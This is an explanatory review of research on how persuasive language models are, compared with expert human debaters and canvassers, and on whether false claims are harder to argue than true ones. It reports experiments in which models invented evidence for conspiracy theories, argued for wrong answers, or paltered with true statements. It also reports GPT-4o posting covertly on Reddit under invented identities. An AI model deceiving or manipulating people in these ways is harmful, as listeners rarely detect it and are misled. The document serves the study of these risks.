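Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the view that the false claims accompanied the extra persuasion but didn't cause it. When they told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it persuaded no better than with the ordinary information prompt. But this was a weak test of whether lying works, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The better evidence is that, among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones weren't more persuasive. The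 false claims may appear because a model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones.

The experiments show that people respond to specific, relevant statements presented as fact, but listeners seem to have trouble telling which ones are false. So even if the content of a conversation is what changes minds, people aren't necessarily responding to the truth.

### Who the listener thinks is talking

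Researchers can test the source explanation by keeping the arguments the same and changing where people think the arguments come from. The results are mixed.

In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, GPT-4o argued with 955 people. The researchers told some of them that their partner was an AI and others that it was an expert. The label made no detectable difference, and neither did a more human style of writing. Of those told it was an expert, 45% later wrote about their partner as a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

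*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI reduced belief more when people thought it was human. The researchers had expected people to be more open to a machine. The 554 participants all had negative views of COVID-19 vaccines and discussed a conspiracy theory they believed. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points among people who thought the same model was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI.

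Some of that gap may come from the design, since the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted their partner was human, which could have left a more trusting group. Ballot and colleagues think people may be warier of AI on health, where the stakes are personal, and that AI's reputation may have worsened since the earlier experiment. Either way, it's hard to argue that these people changed their minds out of deference to a machine.

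On other topics, there is evidence that AI does have an advantage. In a study by Tormala and Lu, described by Stanford University (2025), people were more receptive to opposing messages when they thought an AI had written them. They considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) gives a different reason for a similar result. Participants in experiments by Tomaino and Jung discussed everyday matters of opinion, such as whether it's better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had described AI as having no real opinions, or fixed ones, so participants may have seen little point in trying to persuade it, and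 people who don't argue back are more receptive to the other side's case.

Persuading people this way is less flattering than doing it through evidence or trust, because the listener has stopped testing the argument. It may not work far beyond low-stakes questions, since someone who has refused a vaccine has more to defend than someone who likes to jog before breakfast. Ballot and colleagues also found no reliable difference in how much people argued back under their two labels.

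*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT is less persuasive when people think it is biased against their party. The 2,144 American participants each held a common economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and ChatGPT argued for the view most economists hold. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added partisan details about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him beside Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, depending on which politician the participant was less likely to favour.

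Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the sternest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller reduction. Among people who had agreed strongly with the misconception, 34% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% with the sternest warning.

The warned participants wrote more and argued more, the opposite of what Tomaino saw in people who thought an AI couldn't be persuaded. The two results suggest that beliefs about the source matter partly because they change how hard people argue back. But neither result shows that arguing protects people from persuasion, since someone who distrusts a chatbot may both argue more and believe it less.

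### How the explanations fit together

Content is most likely the main cause. Taking the evidence away reduced the fall in conspiracy belief by about two thirds, while a determined attempt to discredit the source reduced the fall in economic misconceptions by a little over a quarter. The comparison is rough because the beliefs and scales differed, but no experiment on the source or the format has come close to eliminating the effect.

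Conversation persuades people somewhat more than a written message does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. However, Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports research in which neither conversations nor highly customised messages did better than a single basic argument. The advantage measured in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* was only 3 to 4 points, though, so a smaller experiment could easily miss it.

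Even that advantage may come partly from content. A conversation can run far longer than 200 words, and the chatbot can use each reply to choose which objection to answer next. This would explain why the single message in *Just the Facts*, which already answered the participant's reasons, came closer to matching a full conversation than a general political message did.

The source seems to affect how persuasive the arguments are. People who trust AI more change their views more, and people who think it's working for the other party change theirs less, but both groups still respond to the arguments. An AI source can make an argument more or less persuasive. People may see an AI as neutral on the best time to exercise but biased on vaccines, and their trust in it could change quickly if politicians keep calling it biased.

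If content matters most, the persuader doesn't have to be an AI. Costello and colleagues suggest that a person with the same evidence might persuade about as well. But few people can recall the melting point of steel, the wording of a court ruling and the design of the Apollo flag during an argument, let alone type them out in seconds. For this reason, researchers have also tried slowing an AI to human speed.

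## AI compared with human persuaders

In 2019, IBM's AI debating system, Project Debater, argued in front of an audience that governments should subsidise preschool. It lost to Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion. Support for the AI's side fell from 79% to 62% during the debate, and support for Natarajan's rose from 13% to 30%, according to *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, an essay by a longtime competitive debater. Yet 58% of the audience said the AI had given them the more enriching content, and only 20% said Natarajan had.

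### Rough parity until 2025

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies that directly compared language models with human persuaders and found the two about equally persuasive on average. Across 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants, AI's average advantage was 0.02 SD, with a plausible range from 0.05 SD in humans' favour to 0.09 SD in AI's.

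This average is a poor guide to current chatbots. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. Two measured only how persuasive people thought a message was. The results also varied far more than chance would explain. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed the model, topic and format together, AI's performance relative to humans was about half a standard deviation better in conversations than in single messages. But 12 comparisons are too few to separate their effects reliably.

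*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4's messages against those of professional political consultants on 4,955 Americans. GPT-4's ordinary messages moved people 2 to 3 points further on average than the consultants' did. The advantage came almost entirely from messages associated with the political right, such as those against vaccine mandates. GPT-4 and the consultants did about equally well on the other side of each issue, so the result may reflect these particular consultants as much as GPT-4.

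*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known early comparison in live conversation. In the study, 900 people each debated either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status and party. Compared with a human opponent who lacked this information, GPT-4 with it raised the odds of greater agreement by 81%, meaning that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time when the two differed. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which could easily be chance.

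This result is now weaker evidence that personal data makes AI persuasive, which is what many people took it to show. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixes a calculation error and reports that GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive with personal data than without it (p = 0.07). The data may still have helped, since the estimated gain was large and the groups were small. But the much larger British experiment described in the previous section found that information about the listener added less than half a point.

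GPT-4 had also debated under a handicap, because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, and it wrote less than its human opponents did.

AI also did about as well as experienced debaters. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B in 100 formal written debates against 20 such debaters. Independent raters picked it as the winner 51.2% of the time, and its average score ranked sixth among the 21 debaters. It did better than the humans on clarity and confidence, but no better on evidence or originality. However, the raters were judging a contest, and a debater can impress a judge without changing the judge's mind.

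### Expert persuaders against newer models

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* is a much harder test for AI. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, the persuader argued for one of ten British policy stances. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and all had instructions to argue with information.

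The researchers didn't tell listeners whether their partner was a person or an AI, though long replies that arrived within a second presumably led many of them to suspect an AI. The table shows, for the three experiments combined, how much further AI moved people's views than each group of human persuaders did.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Members of the public, recruited online | 8.2 |
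| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm | 5.9 |

The experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses. Each debater also had about five practice conversations with real listeners. The canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers, received the issues a week early and earned £140 an hour.

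Elite debaters were more persuasive than random members of the public, reducing AI's lead by 3.6 points, but AI still led them by 4.6 points. This estimate depends somewhat on the method. The gap was 6.0 points when the debaters were compared only with AI conversations from the same experiment.

AI's lead was largest among the people who are hardest to persuade. It was 8.7 points among listeners who started out fairly opposed to the stance and 3.7 among those who already leaned towards it, partly because the latter had less room to move. Of the listeners who began against the stance, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader. AI led on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 listener subgroups examined. Most of the change in listeners' views had faded by a follow-up months later, although AI was still slightly ahead.

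An average could hide a few unusually persuasive humans, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately. The highest estimate was for a debater who moved people by 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. The statistical method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which could make an exceptional persuader look ordinary. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16 such results if everyone were exactly as persuasive as AI. These experiments therefore show no sign that any individual human was more persuasive than AI.

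### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Perhaps the debaters lost because they didn't know what worked in this setting. They had received no feedback on how much they changed people's minds, and they could have learned from the AI that beat them. To test this, the researchers invited them back, and 43 returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool.

The tool showed debaters their old conversations and how much each listener's view had changed. At any point in a conversation, they could see what the AI would have written in their place. They could also read the AI's instructions and chat with it. They then argued the same issues again for the same rewards, about £10 per conversation.

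After eight hours of coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims. But they became only about 1 point more persuasive, with a plausible range from half a point less to 2.5 points more, and AI still led them by 4.1 points. A year of practice might do more, but the debaters were already skilled and had direct access to the winning method.

In the first experiment, debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers therefore also made a version of the AI that they instructed to write about as much as a debater, and they delayed each of its replies by about 92 seconds.

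Language models are bad at hitting an exact word count, so the researchers reset each model's target every day to bring its overall average to the debaters' level. If the debaters' average is *E*, and a model has averaged *M* words over a share *p* of its planned conversations, its next target is (*E* − *pM*) ÷ (1 − *p*). For example, if the debaters average 54 words and a model has averaged 60 at the halfway point, its next target is 48. The slowed AI ended up averaging 55 words.

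With limits on its length and speed, AI lost its lead over the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way. The researchers randomly assigned listeners to the slow or the fast AI, so the 4.2-point difference between the two AIs is good evidence that the limits made AI less persuasive. They imposed both limits together, so the test can't show which mattered more.

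People will disagree about which version makes for a fair comparison, according to the essay on competitive debating. The better choice depends on what we want to know. The slowed version is better for judging who argues more skilfully with the same number of words, while the fast version is better for predicting who would win people over through a chat window, because nobody who wants to persuade people will make their chatbot wait 92 seconds.

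Slowing the AI down reduced its effect by about 4 points, while at full speed it was 8 points more persuasive than random laypeople. These figures come from different comparisons, but together they suggest that a chatbot limited to human speed would still persuade better than most people.

### What the number of claims explains

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than people because it can fit more information into a conversation. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed. Listeners rated the slow version about 12 points lower on how much it taught them and how strong its arguments were, but only 6 to 7 points lower on how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed talking to it. The slow version also seemed more human, but that apparently didn't make up for providing less information.

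Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was about equally strong among the human groups alone, so it doesn't only reflect AI making more claims than humans. Once the researchers took the number of claims into account, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasive effect between humans and AI.

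But this finding has the same weakness as the earlier one about claims, because the researchers didn't randomly assign how many claims each reply made. A fast reply with many claims is also long, covers more topics and leaves less time to think of objections. The researchers suggest that listeners may have had less chance to argue back, which would explain some of AI's advantage. Even if the number of claims does cause the effect, it is unclear how. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

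The tie between the slow AI and the coached debaters also fits the theory poorly. The debaters' increase of 1.6 claims was a 54% rise, so they went from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. The slow AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The coached debaters were therefore more persuasive per claim, perhaps because they chose better claims or presented them better. The full data weakly support this. At an equal number of claims, humans were an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive, although this difference could be due to chance.

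AI's advantage most likely comes from making more claims, and skilled people seem to partly make up for this by using their few claims well. Talking more about facts doesn't seem to be enough to make a person more persuasive. In 71% of human conversations, persuaders reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were about as persuasive as the rest.

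In a quiz experiment reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that Claude could steer people's answers better than paid human persuaders could. They suggested a different explanation, that AI persuades by expressing more conviction. In the policy experiments, however, AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, and its lead didn't shrink after accounting for such language.

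### Getting people to give money

Changing people's stated opinions doesn't always change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type and found that those that changed attitudes most did not reliably change behaviour most. In a second study, an information-heavy strategy was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting people to sign a petition. AI's lead over human persuaders on policy opinions might therefore not extend to actions.

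In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues used a task that should have favoured the humans. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Either the canvassers or Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people to donate to Save the Children, and each person could then give away any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers instructed Claude to explain, with concrete facts, what a single donation achieves, because this kind of information had moved people to act in an earlier experiment.

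Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average share of the bonus that people donated by 6.6 percentage points, or about 7p. Claude raised it by 21.3 points, 14.7 more than the canvassers did. The proportion of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher after talking to Claude, and those who donated gave about 13p more on average.

The reason Claude did better is less clear. Listeners rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, including making a specific plan to give and appealing to emotion. But someone who has just decided to donate may rate everything about the conversation highly.

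Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, objects that gifts of fractions of a pound may reveal little about real donations. The firm's Save the Children donors gave about £36 each on average (£824,297 ÷ 22,583 donors), which supports this objection. They also gave money they already had, whereas people in the experiment gave from a bonus they had just received. The experiment shows that AI's advantage can extend to a small, immediate action, but the result could be quite different for a monthly donation or a vote.

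### How the two kinds of persuader differ

Because a chatbot writes quickly and has broad knowledge, an unexpected objection slows it down much less than it slows a human debater. The experiments may have exaggerated this difference slightly, because they disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI-written text. A real campaign could give its staff prepared answers to paste.

AI's patience probably mattered less here. The human persuaders often held several conversations in a row, but their results didn't get worse over time, so tiredness doesn't explain why they were less persuasive than the AI. Patience might matter more in a two-hour argument with someone hostile than in a 14-minute conversation with a paid participant.

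AI is also cheaper than human persuaders, but the gap is smaller once the cost of reaching people is included. At £140 an hour, a ten-minute conversation with a canvasser costs about £23, far more than the AI's text. But a campaign also has to find people and get them to talk. Zhongren Chen and colleagues, cited in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), include that cost and estimate that each persuaded voter costs $48–75 with a language model and about $100 with traditional campaigning. Getting someone's attention still costs money with AI, and Simon considers it the harder part.

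People usually have some stake in what they argue for. A volunteer who spends her Saturdays campaigning for a policy shows that she cares about it, and she may refuse to make a case she finds dishonest. A chatbot can argue equally hard for a tax in one conversation and against it in another. Competitive debaters do something similar, since they must defend whichever side they are given, but few other human persuaders do.

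A person can also draw on their own life. Someone whose child was seriously ill with measles can give a first-hand reason to vaccinate, while a chatbot can only report other people's experiences or invent its own. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them, under invented identities including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Its accounts appear to have changed minds more often than about 98% of the forum's human users. That is a striking result outside a paid experiment, but we can't tell how much the false identities contributed.

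Human persuaders often also have a reputation to protect. A friend who misleads you may lose your trust, and a doctor may have to explain bad advice at the next appointment. A chatbot that talks to a stranger once has no relationship to lose, although the company behind it may. Listeners seem to respond to a persuader's track record, at least within a single session. In Liu and colleagues' quiz experiment, where persuaders argued for some wrong answers, people followed Claude less as the quiz went on, while human persuaders kept their influence.

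### Where people may still do better

Every persuader in the expert comparison was a stranger and communicated only by text. The text format may have particularly disadvantaged the canvassers, whose work normally depends on talking to people. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better than the groups tested.

Meeting in person could help human persuaders by adding tone of voice, facial expression and the awkwardness of saying no. It would also remove much of AI's advantage in speed, since nobody can take in 294 spoken words a second. But rapport may add less than we might expect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages, and in which skilled, nonjudgmental listening made video conversations no more persuasive. We can't infer from either result how a person in the room would compare with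 a chatbot.

Linch uses a much broader definition of persuasion, which includes building relationships, holding public attention and spreading new ideologies. By that definition, Linch places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional, mainly because AI persuasion seems to have had little visible effect on the world so far. That is weak evidence about skill, because even a very good persuader will have little effect if few people use it to persuade or few listeners pay attention. But the broader definition does include abilities that researchers can't measure in a 14-minute chat.

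Humans probably have their best chance of matching or beating AI when they already know the listener. A doctor who has treated someone for ten years knows what worries them and has given them reasons to trust her. A friend can bring a subject up again next week, and may persuade someone to listen who would close a chatbot. Messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, but none of these experiments compared AI with someone the listener already knew.

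## Whether true claims are easier to argue than false ones

AI's ability to out-argue experts would be less worrying if it were good only at arguing for the truth. A chatbot told to mislead people would then mostly fail, while one arguing for true claims could still correct them. Researchers call it a truth advantage when a persuader is more successful arguing for true claims than for false ones.

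True claims may be easier to argue than false ones because they usually have more and better evidence behind them. Someone arguing that astronauts landed on the Moon can point to rocks that scientists in many countries have studied, and to reflectors on the surface that observatories still bounce lasers off. Someone who denies the landings has to explain away all of this evidence, and each explanation is another claim the listener can doubt.

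But a liar can also invent evidence, such as a signed confession, when an honest persuader may have only a grainy photograph to show. The listener can't go to an archive to check during the conversation, so the invented confession may persuade them as well as a real one would.

### Arguing for and against the same theories

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026, first version) tested which of these effects is stronger in people who were uncertain about a conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, and GPT-4o was randomly assigned to argue against it (debunking) or for it (which the researchers call "bunking"). The researchers used a version of the model with most of its safeguards removed and allowed it to invent evidence for either side.

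One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. This rose to 99% after the chatbot cited classified documents and said that independent laboratories had found barium, aluminium and strontium in the air.

Most people moved much less than that. Bunking raised belief by an average of 13.7 points (13.6 in the revised version), and debunking lowered it by 12.1 points. The difference could easily be chance. In a second experiment with 814 people, the standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference, because the standard model argued for conspiracies just as readily. Some newer models do so less readily, and GPT-5.2 mostly refused in a fourth experiment added in the revised version.

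On average, the chatbot was no more persuasive when arguing for true claims than for false ones, but the sizes of the shifts differed. In the first experiment, 16% of people shifted by 40 points or more after debunking, compared with 8% after bunking. Shifts of 10 or 20 points were more common after bunking. The chatbot persuaded many people that a theory might be partly true, and persuaded a smaller number to largely abandon one.

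Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large or lasting changes of mind. The pattern could also arise because people's ratings started at about 55 on average, which left more room to fall than to rise. Someone who starts at 65, for example, can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, so it needs another test.

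A more basic problem is that the experiments use conspiracy theories as a stand-in for false claims. Some people discussed whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which may turn out to be true. If some of the theories participants were unsure about have decent evidence behind them, the results could make false claims look more persuasive than they are. But bunking also worked for theories that are plainly false. Among the 43 people who discussed whether 9/11 was an inside job, bunking raised belief by about 19 points, although debunking lowered it by 26.

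### How people reacted to the misleading chatbot

In the first two experiments, people rated the bunking chatbot more highly than the debunking one. In the first, they rated its arguments as stronger (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8) and said it told them more that they hadn't heard before (6.2 out of 10, compared with 5.1). They also found it less adversarial. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after bunking. They thought the two chatbots were about equally unbiased.

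Participants may have rated the bunking chatbot higher because they had picked theories they found partly credible, and it agreed with them while the debunking chatbot disagreed. The bunking chatbot could also invent evidence that was new to them, whereas many people already know the official account of a famous event. However, an analysis pooling all four experiments found higher ratings for debunking, so people may not generally prefer the misleading chatbot.

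The new beliefs were easy to correct. After the bunking conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI might have given them false information. A second chatbot then used the transcript to rebut the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

This was close to an ideal correction. The researchers who had arranged the deception told people about it within minutes, and the chatbot correcting them had exact information about what they had heard. Someone misled by a chatbot at home will rarely have any of these advantages.

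Some of the belief produced by the bunking may also have persisted after the correction. People who only had the debunking conversation ended up 12.1 points below their starting level, about twice as far below as people who were misled and then corrected. That comparison is rough because the chatbot that corrected misled people was meant to address particular claims rather than argue against the whole theory.

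### Telling the chatbot to use only accurate claims

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed the standard GPT-4o to argue using only accurate and truthful claims (a "truth constraint") and withdrew its permission to invent evidence. A language model with web search then rated the accuracy of the chatbots' claims from 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief after bunking | Fall in belief after debunking | Accuracy when bunking | Accuracy when debunking |
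|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most safeguards removed | 13.7 | 12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| Standard, with truth constraint | 4.8 | 11.2 | 90 | 91 |

The truth constraint reduced the effect of bunking by about 60% but had little effect on debunking, so the truth gained an advantage it hadn't had before.

Part of the reduction came from the about 15% of bunking conversations in which the chatbot didn't really argue for the theory. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. The researchers read 60 of them and found that the chatbot often began by supporting the theory, then drifted into arguing against it as it brought up accurate information.

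Belief rose by an average of 4.8 points across all the bunking conversations, so it must have risen by about 8 points in those where the chatbot kept to its side. That is roughly two thirds of the rise the standard model produced without the constraint. About half of the constraint's benefit therefore came from the chatbot changing sides, and the other half from its weaker arguments.

The results also suggest that the earlier false claims weren't just mistakes. The same model made much more accurate claims when it was instructed to, so it could often avoid false claims but made them when its instructions allowed it. This fits the behavioural definition of deception.

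Some caution is needed because the researchers ran the experiments one after another instead of randomly assigning people to a chatbot with or without the constraint, and participants in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average. But if those participants had simply been harder to persuade, debunking should have worked less well on them too, and it was not reliably less effective.

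### Misleading with true statements

A rise of 8 points is still a lot for a chatbot whose claims were nearly as accurate as the debunking chatbot's. Costello and colleagues think it was misleading people with true statements, a practice known as paltering.

A chatbot could use only true statements to suggest that the Moon landings were faked. It could say that NASA erased its original tapes of the Apollo 11 broadcast, that the United States was desperate to beat the Soviet Union, and that the US government has lied to the public about other things. It would only have to leave out that good copies of the broadcast survive and that the Soviet Union, which had every reason to expose a fake, never disputed the landing.

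In the first two experiments too, the chatbot apparently didn't need many false claims to mislead people. Most of the bunking chatbot's claims were accurate even when it was free to make things up. In the quarter of bunking conversations where its claims were most accurate, belief still rose by 13.4 points in the first experiment and 9.7 in the second, not much less than the overall averages.

Misleading people with true statements is harder to catch than lying. A fact-checker who reads the conversation sentence by sentence will find nothing false, and neither will software that looks for false claims. To spot the problem, someone has to know what the chatbot left out, and a person who knows that probably didn't need the conversation.

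Still, having to use accurate facts limits a persuader. There are only so many true facts that make a false theory look good, and the chatbot couldn't invent a more convincing fact when the listener objected. That may be why its arguments became weaker, although the experiment can't separate this from other effects of the instruction, such as a more cautious tone.

### Questions with a right answer

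With quiz questions, researchers don't have to decide which conspiracy theories are false. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people answered ten two-option questions, including trivia and short-term forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

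| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right one | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Compared with them, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. The human persuaders changed accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction. When the researchers left out the forecasting questions, Claude raised accuracy by about 14 points and lowered it by about 19.

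In the same experiment, people chose the answer Claude was arguing for 89% of the time when that answer was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. Most of that gap existed before Claude wrote anything, because people tend to choose right answers anyway, so the gap exaggerates how much more persuasive the arguments for right answers were.

Measured in percentage points, true claims had no advantage, but there were also fewer wrong answers to correct than right answers to change. Of every 100 answers people gave alone, about 30 were wrong and 70 were right. On balance, Claude corrected 12 of the wrong answers (41%) and changed 15 of the right answers to wrong ones (22%). By this measure, Claude was nearly twice as successful when arguing for the truth. Human persuaders corrected 26% of wrong answers and changed 11% of right ones, so their success rate was more than twice as high when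 they argued for the truth.

The second measure comes closer to showing whether it's easier to talk someone out of a mistake than out of a correct belief. But people are probably less sure of the answers they get wrong, and unsure people are easier to persuade. An apparent advantage for true claims could therefore result from differences in confidence.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) took people's confidence into account in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They wrote 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, which people got right only about half the time. After answering and rating their confidence, each person discussed five of the questions with an adviser, who sometimes argued for a right answer and sometimes for a wrong one. The researchers chose the five questions partly by how confident the person had been.

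In each of the first two experiments, the last conversation was about a question the person had answered with little confidence, around 20% on average. GPT-4.5 argued against whatever answer they had given. In the first experiment, it persuaded people 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second experiment also found no advantage for true claims on these questions.

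The results were different when people felt sure of their answers. Each person's first conversation was always about a question they had answered with high confidence, whether or not they were correct. Across the two experiments, GPT-4.5 changed people's answers in 84% of these conversations when it argued for the correct answer and 57% when it argued for an incorrect one.

The fourth experiment tested this more carefully, with people who were about 90% confident in the answer under discussion. Their adviser was another participant in some conversations and GPT-5 in the rest. The human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% of the time when they argued for a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time when it argued for the truth and 63% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. GPT-5's advantage when arguing for the truth narrowly missed the usual threshold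 for statistical significance, and the experiment was too small to establish that this advantage was smaller than the human advisers' advantage.

A likely reason is that people who are confident and right usually know something that a false argument has to contradict. People who are guessing have nothing to check the argument against, so a false explanation of why a boat rises or sinks can sound as convincing as the true one.

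The advantage also seems to depend on hearing reasons. In the third experiment, some people saw only a message that called one answer correct, without explaining why. Among those who never learned the correct answers, this message changed 25% of answers when it was true and 32% when it was false, compared with 81% and 48% in conversation. So the true answers don't seem to have been more believable in themselves. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each person's adviser was either right in every conversation or wrong in every one, and in the first conversation the gap was only 65% to 59%.

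When the human advisers had to argue against their own answers, they succeeded 74% of the time if the position they were assigned was true and 26% if it was false. When they defended their own answers, the gap was much smaller, 56% to 43%. People seem to be poor at arguing for a claim they reject, unless it is true. Perhaps they can't find convincing reasons, or perhaps their doubts show.

It would be useful to know whether chatbots are any better than people at making a dishonest case. A model can write a fluent argument for either answer, and GPT-5 was nearly as successful when arguing for falsehoods as the human advisers were when arguing for the truth. If people find it harder to argue dishonestly, that has presumably protected listeners a little, and they may lose some of that protection when an AI is arguing.

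### Whether listeners notice false claims

False claims would be harder to argue if listeners could recognize them. Political conversations are a good place to test whether they can, because these conversations contain many claims and few listeners know the subject well. In the experiments that compared AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked the conversations and asked listeners whether their partner had lied or made things up.

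Listeners' answers were almost unrelated to the accuracy of the claims they heard. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense of having been lied to was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with changes in people's views. The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If people had been discounting the inaccurate claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor.

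These are only correlations, and many of the false claims were probably small errors, such as a wrong percentage or date. People can't spot these just by listening, and a wrong percentage may not matter if the correct one would support the same argument. Listeners might notice larger lies more often, but a campaign meant to mislead people could use false claims they don't notice.

People can also miss larger errors. In their second experiment, Jones and colleagues had GPT-4.5 argue for the wrong answer in four conversations in a row, without telling people the correct answers. In the fifth conversation, it persuaded them 89% of the time, compared with 90% for a GPT-4.5 that had been right all four times.

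People were somewhat suspicious of the adviser that gave wrong answers, but not enough to stop following its advice. When asked afterwards how often the adviser had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 4 to the one that had always been wrong before the last question and 3 to the one that had always been right.

They were also poor at working out why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, people learned the correct answer after each conversation, and they relied less on the adviser that kept getting things wrong. But they thought mistakes and instructions to mislead them were about equally likely explanations. The difference matters because an adviser that makes mistakes on one subject may still be reliable on another, while one told to mislead people may not be.

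Liu and colleagues found that people can sometimes tell when an AI is misleading them. Claude's influence faded during the quiz, mainly because people became less likely to follow it when it argued for wrong answers. This likelihood fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while people followed its correct advice about as much at the end as at the beginning.

Knowing the answer to one question seems to have helped people resist Claude on later ones. People who stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it had followed Claude 72.6% of the time before that, and followed it 60.5% of the time afterwards. This analysis was post hoc, so it's only suggestive. But it fits the other results, because people who already know one answer can use it to test the persuader.

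### What truth can do without help

True claims seem easier to argue than false ones when the listener already knows something about the subject and can hear and question the reasons. Under those conditions, people are harder to talk out of a correct belief than a mistaken one. Human persuaders also seem to struggle to defend a falsehood they don't believe.

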